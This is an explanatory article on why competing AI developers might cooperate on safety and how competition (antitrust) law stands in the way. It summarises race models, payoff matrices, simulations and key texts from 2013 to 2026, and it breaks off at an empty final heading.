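# Safety Cooperation Among Competing AI Developers and the Obstacle of Competition Law

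## The proposal and the legal problem it raised

Safety cooperation among AI developers, or labs, is the idea that companies competing to build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, should keep to a common standard of safety work. For example, they might all test a system before release and hold it back if it fails. Researchers began to propose this in the 2010s because they feared that a company racing its rivals would drop whatever slowed it down, including safety work. Some proposals involved little more than shared norms and joint research. Under the most demanding, a company would stop competing altogether once a careful rival came close to building a system of human-level generality. By 2019 a few researchers had noticed that cooperation might conflict with competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. It exists to keep firms competing and forbids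 many agreements between rivals, which might include a pact among the leading developers to proceed more carefully.

### Who was building advanced AI

Universities lost their lead in AI to companies during the 2010s. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, academic groups released most of the significant machine-learning models until 2014, but in 2022 industry produced 32 and academia three. The newest systems needed large amounts of data and computing power, which favoured companies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, from the University of California institute IGCC, puts industry's share of the notable models of 2024 at nearly 90 percent.

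Much of the worry about racing concerned a narrower set of projects, those aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 such projects in 37 countries, the largest with over 100 times the staff of the smallest. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) reported that about half of all AGI projects, including some of the largest, were in corporations. The 2020 survey found no large government projects, military or civilian, and concluded that states might enter the field mainly as regulators of private work. It relied on openly published information, so it would have missed a secret state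 programme. It also found that one cluster of corporate projects worked on safety and said they meant to benefit humanity, while a cluster of small private firms showed no safety activity, so cooperation among the first cluster would not by itself bind the second.

If companies were building AI, it was natural to think that they would also make the decisions that mattered for safety, such as how long to test, what to publish and when to release. Jade Leung, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), arguing that companies were better suited than governments to solve the coordination problems around AI and had the right incentives to do so. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield took a milder view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), based on what regulators lacked. They observed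 that little regulation aimed at AI existed yet and that writing it well would require detailed knowledge of the technology. A company that disliked one country's rules could also move to another. All three worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in the answer. Still, in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's plain-language summary of the paper, Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark expected legal and political mechanisms to play an important part as well.

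### Price wars and polluted rivers

Two filling stations on opposite sides of a road could both charge a profitable price if neither undercut the other. But each owner knows that a slightly lower price would draw customers from across the road, and expects the other to know it too, so both cut prices until they earn almost nothing. This is a collective action problem, which Askell and colleagues define as a situation in which all the parties would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each believes it is in its own interest not to.

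"All the parties" here means the two owners. Drivers are not part of the game, but they benefit from it because they get cheap petrol. If the owners agreed to keep their prices high, they would solve their collective action problem at the drivers' expense. Lawyers call a deal like this, between firms that compete with each other, a horizontal agreement. A vertical agreement is between firms at different stages of supply, such as a refinery and a filling station. Hua and Belfield (2021) explain in *AI & Antitrust* that the law treats horizontal agreements more harshly because coordination between competitors is more likely to do serious harm to competition, and price fixing is the textbook example.

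A second example is two factories that discharge waste water into the same river. A filter costs money, so a factory that fits one while its rival does not will have to charge more and lose sales. Neither factory fits a filter, and people downstream, who may never have bought anything from either one, drink polluted water. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality. Competition drives both examples, but in the second it leaves the public worse off, and an agreement between the factories to fit filters would benefit the public.

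Askell and colleagues illustrate this contrast with price wars and pollution. They add that pollution is a collective action problem *for the factories* only if the factories also dislike the outcome, for example because they draw their own water from the river. If the factories do not care, they have no reason to agree among themselves to pollute less, and someone else will have to make them clean up.

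In a race to the bottom on safety, each developer cuts safety work to keep up with its rivals, and all of them end up with riskier systems. One company trims its testing to move faster, and the rivals it overtakes trim theirs to catch up. The companies are left in roughly the same positions as if nobody had cut testing, but every system is more dangerous. This resembles the river far more than the filling stations, provided the resulting level of safety is lower than is good for society and lower than the companies themselves would like. Askell and colleagues say they believe many companies do want safer systems than a race would give them, and they point to some signs of this, such as the safety teams that companies had set up. The case for *voluntary* cooperation depends heavily on this belief, since companies content with the risk would have no reason to cooperate.

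In this literature, a developer "cooperates" when it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work and "defects" when it fails to. A developer can cooperate in this sense and still compete hard with other companies, just as the two filling stations could compete on price while both made sure that their tanks did not leak.

### Why competition law stands in the way

Competition law is based on the premise that rivalry serves the public by lowering prices and pushing firms to make better products, whereas the safety proposals assume that some of the rivalry between AI developers endangers the public. Hua and Belfield call the tension between cooperation and the goals of competition law "inherent". Firms compete hard partly because they do not know what their rivals will do next, and European law aims to preserve this "strategic uncertainty". A developer deciding whether to spend six more months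 on testing, however, wants to be confident that its rivals will do the same. The most important provisions are Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids agreements between firms that restrict competition. American developers must consider both, because the European rule can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU.

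In the river example, filters cost money, so the factories' customers would pay more to protect people downstream. Competition law has traditionally focused on the welfare of consumers rather than society as a whole, although Hua and Belfield note that critics increasingly challenge that focus. An agreement to release AI systems later would likewise make subscribers wait longer for a better product, while many of the people it protected from an accident might never have subscribed to anything. A regulator who knows only that two rivals have agreed to release later also cannot tell whether they did it to finish their safety tests or to avoid the expense of competing.

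The severity of the conflict depends on what the developers agree to. They can agree on a minimum set of safety tests and still compete over everything else, but a promise to stop competing with a rival directly restricts the competition that the law protects. Hua and Belfield thought that most of the trouble was avoidable and that cooperation, if companies structured it carefully, "should not raise serious competition law concerns". They also saw that the law could discourage even lawful cooperation, because companies unsure of where they stand may avoid working together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter collaboration between labs even where its benefits are demonstrable, and Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help settle whether and how labs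 can work together on safety standards.

### The main texts, 2013 to 2021

The argument took shape over eight years, in a handful of documents by people who in several cases knew one another.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. The Future of Humanity Institute issued it as an eight-page technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Its remedies included building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. It also recommended encouraging teams to merge, to reduce the number racing. The report does not mention competition law, although competition authorities review mergers between rivals because such mergers reduce the number of competitors.

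The idea became a public principle in 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference for researchers at Asilomar in California, which produced a list of 23 principles. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) have since collected 5,720 signatures. The fifth principle, headed "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It is about ordinary development work (the eighteenth deals with an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons). It does not specify any standards or any way to check whether a team has complied.

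*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected comments from people the institute itself had consulted, several of whom had doubts. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, expected the principle to be difficult to police. The philosopher Susan Schneider pointed to countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy, and Patrick Lin, also a philosopher, thought that a cooperative research culture would have to come first. The psychologist Joshua Greene and Elon Musk gave different reasons why anyone would cut corners. Greene called it "an act of selfishness", a decision to put private gain above the public good. Musk described something closer to compulsion, saying that if your competitor races towards AI and you do not, "they will crush you". The case for cooperation is much stronger on Musk's account, because a company under compulsion might welcome an arrangement that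 let everyone slow down together, whereas a selfish company has to be restrained. None of the people quoted asked whether such an arrangement would be legal.

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of its guiding principles. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Researchers later called this promise the Assist Clause.

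By mid-2019 a small community was working on the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, reports on a strategy meeting on cooperation held in San Francisco that June. Participants included people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, as well as Leung and the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield. The report quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, on the need to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which safety gets cut. Three weeks after the meeting, OpenAI announced the paper by Askell and colleagues, which examines the conditions under which developers would cooperate, as the Asilomar principle had said they should, and names five factors that make cooperation more likely.

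Researchers were by then already considering the legal question. Belfield had written an unpublished manuscript in March 2019 on antitrust objections to the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by developers to give away part of any extremely large future profits. Askell and colleagues cited forthcoming work by Cullen O'Keefe on a form of industry self-regulation that would comply with antitrust law. The first long treatment came in 2021, when Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, a practising competition lawyer, published their article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation, including the Assist Clause, information exchange and standard setting, and considered whether each would breach EU law and how companies could lower the risk. They assumed that both the law and the cooperation were worth having, and deliberately did not address whether competition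 law does AI governance more good than harm.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four paying subscribers sued the companies in US federal court in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between labs, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had replied that the work could begin without one.

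## How competition could erode safety, and when rivals would cooperate

An agreement on safety is worth a conflict with competition law only if developers would neglect safety without one. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues used a formal model to argue that they would. The model describes a single race with one decision and one winner, and leaves out nearly everything about real companies.

### A race in which caution costs speed

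Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, its skill at building AI, is a random number between zero and a maximum called μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.75 has a 75% chance of success and a 25% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the outcome, because only the first AI matters.

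Since safety is subtracted from capability, μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains one point, while skill can differ by up to ten. If μ is 0.1, skipping precautions matters far more than skill, and teams take almost none unless they hardly care who wins.

The model's other important quantity is how much teams care about who wins, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or *e*. A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. At an enmity of 0, a team is equally happy for a rival to win, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity between companies need not involve ill will. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory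 to a disaster: being first may not be worth much, and a disaster might damage the wider economy the firm depends on.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, and neither knows any capability, even its own. Both begin at full safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of finishing first rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the gain is about 0.0067. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk, but only in the half of cases in which this team wins, so the loss is 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team does the same, which makes the odds even again, and each can then gain by cutting further. The process slows down because winning becomes less attractive as the winner's AI becomes more dangerous. At a safety level of 0.75, the gain and loss from a further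 cut would both be 0.005, so both teams stop. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Each team still has a 50 percent chance of winning, but there is now a 25 percent chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375, so both would have gained from an enforceable promise to stay at full safety. With *n* teams, the safety level in this case is μ/(*e* × *n*), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. Halving the enmity in the example would therefore remove the danger.

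### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes more care the more capable it is, because it can do so and stay competitive. In the two-team example, it sets its safety level at half its capability.

When all teams' capabilities are public, the strongest team only needs to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. With an enmity of 1, it sets its safety equal to its lead. If it took any more care, the runner-up could overtake it while still taking some precautions, and would do so. If two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, the winner's safety is only 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If each team had known only its own capability, the winner would have chosen a safety of 0.6, for a risk of 40 percent. But if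 the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.2, making them public eliminates the risk, because the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might deal out, the formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
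| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them. More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

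The findings on information and enmity lead to conflicting practical advice. Secrecy keeps teams ignorant of how close their rivals are, but Armstrong and colleagues recognised that it can also make it harder to build trust, which they wanted in order to reduce enmity. A developer that opened its laboratory to a rival might reassure the rival or alarm it.

### What later models changed

The finding about information has held up least well. It depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins, regardless of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but made the better performer more likely, rather than certain, to win. They call the strength of the link between performance and winning decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52 percent chance of winning;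 at 50, it gives 99 percent. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Public knowledge leads close rivals to take more risks and distant rivals to take fewer, and the second effect is stronger when luck plays a large part. The paper is about states building military technology, and one of its examples is the atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

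In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), secrecy is harmful. The model has two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the danger is low, but if it is high they hold back even without a government forcing them to. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. It is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead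 before its rival notices and responds. Monitoring a rival's progress in this way would not help the teams in Armstrong's model, because they choose once and cannot respond afterward.

Later work has given more support to the finding that more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and found that splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for the winner. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Consolidation is one of the policies that can help in some circumstances,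 and Armstrong and colleagues had similarly recommended mergers.

Modellers disagree about how much one careful company can achieve. According to UChicago News, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a weaker effect. He simulated three labs during the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they take 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

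In Gan's racing case, each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety. Requiring every lab to put in 25 percent, while leaving them free to race, cuts the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent. If that is roughly right, the modest cooperation described by Askell and colleagues, in which companies keep up safety work and compete on everything else, would leave much of the danger in place. These numbers are illustrative, though. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that his labs would race as fast as he had assumed.

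Other researchers doubt that racing always calls for a remedy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. An unsafe developer moves faster than a safe one, for example 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings. If the risk of a setback is 60 percent and the prize can be won soon, two safe developers earn half the prize each, or 0.5. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only 40 percent of the time, which is worth 0.6, and the safe developer gets almost nothing. Two unsafe developers earn 0.3 each. Unsafe development therefore spreads, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had been safe.

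This happens only when the risk lies between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers learn to be careful on their own, and below it, they all do better by taking risks. When the prize is far off and day-to-day income matters more, safe strategies tend to win, though in some conditions developers as a group would gain from taking more risks. But "better" here means better for the average developer. If a developer's risk-taking endangers other people, the risk to the developer might be low while the risk to the public is not.

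Penalizing all unsafe work would also slow developers in low-risk races, where speed does good. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, therefore use a model in which developers choose whether to sign a safety pledge that takes effect only if the other side signs too. A developer that breaks the pledge is slowed down, while one that never signed may take risks without penalty. In races where recklessness does damage, this produced more safety than penalties alone. The approach depends on someone being able to detect a broken pledge and slow the offender down.

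### An experiment with human players

Models rely on assumptions about how competitors will behave. To see what people would do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback, which applied only if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

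The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction came true. Looking further into the data from 338 players, they found that the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Being ahead made careful players less likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, and it depended on what the player had just done. The players were also gambling with their own earnings, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone. It does support one part of the race argument, that people become more reckless when their rivals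 are reckless.

### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race each other into selling untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that older industries have had to bear more of the cost of their safety failures. Customers avoid dangerous products, injured people sue, and regulators keep unsafe products off the market. Together these pressures set a minimum level of safety that competition cannot erode, and Askell and colleagues argue that this minimum is lower for AI.

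Market pressure improves safety only if buyers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Few customers could inspect the software that flies an aeroplane, and a large neural network is even harder to examine because specialists themselves struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if the first failure might be irreversible. Developers may also overestimate how safe their products are and, despite good intentions, spend too little on safety. And many of the people at risk are not customers. When a court buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending, the bias harms defendants rather than the court.

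Lawsuits could make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but future generations cannot sue, and some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one company. Because a company cannot pay out more than it has, it may also give too little weight to a disaster that would cost many times its value.

Askell and colleagues add that regulators who cannot measure a system's danger may be too strict as easily as too lax. Slow-reacting rules also suit AI badly because automated systems can do damage faster than people can intervene, as trading algorithms have done in sudden market crashes. If AI progress came in a sudden leap, lawsuits and customer reactions might come too late to influence the company responsible for it. Askell and colleagues therefore expected measures taken in advance, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight,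 to work better in that case.

Competition and weak incentives to invest in safety are separate problems. A company certain to be first would still invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile. Competition makes speed more valuable, so the same company spends less on safety when rivals are close behind. Askell and colleagues think a race could go on until winning was barely worth it for the winner. They do not believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it in order to examine a bad case.

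### When it pays to cooperate

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to keep up an acceptable level of safety work. A developer's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **It defects** | *c* | *d* |

A developer's trust in its rival is *p*, the probability it assigns to the rival cooperating. If the developer cooperates, its payoff is *a* when the rival also cooperates and *b* when the rival defects, so its average payoff is *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*. If it defects, its payoffs in those two cases are *c* and *d* respectively, and its average payoff is *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*. Askell and colleagues assume that the developer cooperates when cooperating has the higher average payoff.

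If *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, cooperating is worth 4*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of being careful will therefore cut corners, although both would be better off if both were careful.

Raising the value of cooperating or lowering the value of defecting makes cooperation more likely. The five factors correspond to the five quantities that can change these values. The table shows how a one-point change in one payoff affects the example, with an illustration of each factor from OpenAI's summary of the paper.

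| Factor | Change | Trust needed | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Above 2/3, as before, but easier to reach | Companies reveal how much they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises from 4 to 5 | Above 1/2 | Fraud and risk staff from different companies meet to improve everyone's methods |
| Low exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | Above 1/2 | A manufacturer that kept using lead solder could not sell in the EU, so it was no threat to those that had switched |
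| Low advantage | *c* falls from 3 to 2 | Above 1/2 | A company that departs from the USB standard makes a plug that fits few devices |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 2 to 1 | Above 1/2 | The Three Mile Island accident moved the nuclear industry to set up its own inspection body |

With *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, a developer does better by defecting whatever its rival does, so even certainty that the rival will cooperate is not enough to make it cooperate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance helps only if something cuts *c* below 3, such as a fine for releasing an untested system. At *c* = 2, for example, the developer needs a trust of just over 1/2. The earlier example is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In a stag hunt, careful companies may need only good evidence about each other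 to cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual assumption that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

More trust can even make a developer less likely to cooperate. Suppose mutual carelessness would be so disastrous that a developer would rather be the only careful one (*a* = 3, *b* = 2, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0). It will then cooperate only if its trust is below 2/3, because if it is confident that its rival is being careful, it can take the risks itself. Askell and colleagues mention such cases in their notes and set them aside, but the risk of a shared catastrophe could create one.

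Developers deal with each other repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier. A company that cheats can expect others to stop cooperating, so it gains less by cheating, while a company that keeps its word can expect to benefit when others keep theirs. Trust can grow as each side's good conduct encourages the other's, or collapse as each responds to the other's bad conduct. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness helps, because it stops a single misunderstanding from starting a collapse. Very rapid progress would weaken these incentives to cooperate by making the race more like a single encounter. A close contest would also weaken them, because a small amount of corner-cutting might put a company in front. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's Assist Clause as one attempt to address the danger of a close contest.

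### Four ways to improve the odds

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies, which they chose because each should help with at least one factor and is unlikely to harm the others much.

Askell and colleagues would begin by correcting false beliefs. A company that thinks safety problems are trivial underrates both the harm of a race and the benefit of avoiding one. A company that cares only about beating its rival will see less to gain from a deal that helps both. Correcting these errors would bring the companies' estimates of all four payoffs closer to the true values. Companies would also trust each other more if they knew they shared the same concerns, which they could show through public statements such as the Asilomar principles.

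Joint research could change the payoffs. If several companies develop a cheap way to test systems, each loses less by being careful when the others are not, and gains less by skipping the tests. Working together also lets each company see what the others are doing, which builds trust, and projects with obvious public benefits make the rewards of cooperation easier to see. Askell and colleagues suggest shared benchmarks, shared data for safety research and common defences against the misuse of synthetic media, provided the work promotes competition and complies with antitrust law.

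Greater openness lets companies see whether others are keeping to a standard, which raises trust and makes secret defection less tempting. A company might publish the reasons for its release decisions, admit outside visitors or pay people who find faults in its systems. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies open up to each other gradually, so that none risks much at any one step. They do not want complete openness, which could expose private data or help people misuse AI.

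The last strategy is to reward careful companies and penalise careless ones. Customers, investors, the law, and public praise and blame can all do some of this. One suggested reward specific to AI is early access to the newest computing hardware. Askell and colleagues think such incentives, if done well, would improve all five factors at once, and legal penalties could sharply reduce the gain from defecting. In a prisoner's dilemma, that makes incentives the most important of the four strategies whenever trust alone cannot work, though Askell and colleagues do not rank them.

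### Whether being first really pays

Both arguments depend on a reward for speed. In Armstrong's model the first AI ends the race, and Askell and colleagues assume that coming first is worth more than coming second. A company with an early lead can patent its inventions, hire scarce researchers and win customers who will find it inconvenient to leave. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clear. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh the leader's, and accept that the same may be true of AI. If so, companies would have less reason to race.

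They reply by limiting the claim. They describe the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they do not predict that those scenarios will occur. They also drop the assumption that the race has a finishing line. Companies may race to stay ahead year after year, and the same pressure applies as long as several are close together and none has an unassailable lead. A company that pulls far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

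Work on states and military AI does not settle the question either. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) considers the possibility that technology from private companies will spread quickly, leaving the first country to adopt it with little advantage, but also that military uses may be harder to copy. In Gan's simulation, if all three labs published their capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that actual publication is slower and less complete.

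Companies' beliefs about the advantage of being first may matter more than the actual advantage, because the payoffs in the table are expectations. A company that wrongly thinks second place is worthless will cut corners as readily as one that is right. If late movers do well in AI, persuading developers of this would itself be a safety measure, and would fall under the first of the four strategies.

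### Defection that nobody sees

The table gives each company two choices, but real companies can spend a little less on testing, or test everything except the feature they are least sure of. Askell and colleagues admit that their model is too simple, because cooperation comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether anyone has broken an agreement. They call for a more realistic model, and add that their analysis is probably too pessimistic because it treats the race as a single encounter, while repeated dealings make cooperation more likely.

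That reply works only if companies can see what happened in the last encounter. A company that cannot tell whether its rival has cheated may punish an honest one or trust a dishonest one. Askell and colleagues say that nobody can yet measure the risks of an AI system well, and they use this to explain why customers and regulators cannot make developers act safely. The same problem must also make it difficult for developers to check on each other.

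Their answer is openness, and Fudenberg and Koh's results support it, since restraint between firms in their model becomes harder to sustain the longer progress stays hidden. Companies will find some promises easier to check than others, because counting computing power or the months before a release is easier than judging whether a safety test was thorough. But figures on computing power and release timing come close to describing a company's research plans, which competition law gives it good reason to keep from its rivals.

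### Talk of a race

Another objection is that the theory might help bring about what it describes. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that both an actual AI race and talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or increase the risk of conflict. They asked what researchers could do about this and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), on rivalry between countries, likewise argues that the story of an "AI arms race" is wrong about the risks of AI and creates new ones.

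The payoff table shows how this could happen without any change in the technology. A manager who constantly hears that AI is a race will expect competitors to cut corners, which lowers *p*. The manager may also come to believe that a careful company will be left with nothing and a reckless one will take everything, which lowers *b* and raises *c*. All three changes make defection look wiser, and the first company to defect gives the others real evidence of a race. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is consistent with this last step, because players responded to unsafe choices with unsafe choices. It did not test the effect of wording, since every group was given the same description of the game.

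Askell and colleagues largely agree with the objection. They warn against needlessly hostile language about AI development "lest it become self-fulfilling", and they say the same of their own assumption that companies care only about profit. They reply that it is an open question whether a race will cause a collective action problem and how serious it would be. They still want developers to hear the warning, but also to hear that their rivals may share their concerns and that cooperation could leave them all better off.

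## Why cooperation was thought possible without government

If a race would leave every developer worse off, they would all gain by ending it. Askell and colleagues therefore expected companies, and not only regulators, to look for a way to end it. They call the extra value a company can expect from cooperation its cooperation surplus. A company should be willing to spend up to this surplus to secure cooperation, for example through an industry body that inspects its members. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer gets 4 if both sides are careful and 2 if neither is, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2 for an arrangement certain to make both careful.

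But a developer that wants an arrangement may still break it. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual care was worth 3 and mutual carelessness 1, so the surplus is again 2. Yet a developer that cheats while its rival keeps its word gets 5, so it has good reason to help found the industry body and sign its code, then ignore the code.

### What companies knew and governments did not

Much of the case for acting through companies rested on doubts about governments. Regulators lacked information, and Askell and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can also discourage innovation and even increase the danger to the public. They add that because AI companies can move easily, one country's rules might lead countries to compete over regulation without making development any safer. But they also cite research in which such competition, along with cooperation between countries, sometimes made regulation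 stricter.

Leung made the fullest case for companies in a talk in 2018. She argued that laws soon go out of date because they are written as if a technology will not change. Governments that do not understand an uncertain technology tend either to restrict it early out of fear or to do too little too late. Their authority also stops at the border, while the problem is global. AI labs, by contrast, employ the experts, are the first to see where the research is heading, and already hire and sell worldwide.

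Leung argued that even a company interested only in profit would want to shape the rules early, because it might otherwise face rules like the blanket bans and export controls that had cost biotechnology firms money. It would also want to avoid offending customers and staff, and it needs a functioning society to sell to. She pointed out that companies had led before. Firms that make DNA to order began screening orders for malicious uses a couple of years before the US government made screening its policy, and IBM and others developed strong encryption that later became an American standard. Because public standards followed in both cases, the examples are better evidence that companies can go first than that they can act alone.

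Involving governments might also have been dangerous, because the talk of a race that worried Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh might have led a government to try to build powerful AI before its enemies did. As long as no state had a large project of its own, companies still had a chance to agree on safety first.

Readers of Leung's talk disputed her picture of regulation. One called it a straw man, because modern regulators often set broad goals and let a company choose its methods if it can show it has taken suitable precautions. They can also hold senior managers personally responsible. Two or three years later, a colleague of Leung's said he agreed less with her first two claims, that states were poorly equipped to lead and that labs were better placed. By then the European Commission had proposed a comprehensive AI law, and people had a better idea of what sensible AI policy would look like. He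 still thought companies were well placed to develop technical standards, but not to decide how the United States should update its antitrust law. He agreed that companies had some incentive to act in the public interest but was unsure that it outweighed their other incentives. By 2026 the leaders of several developers were calling on governments to act.

### Competing to be trusted

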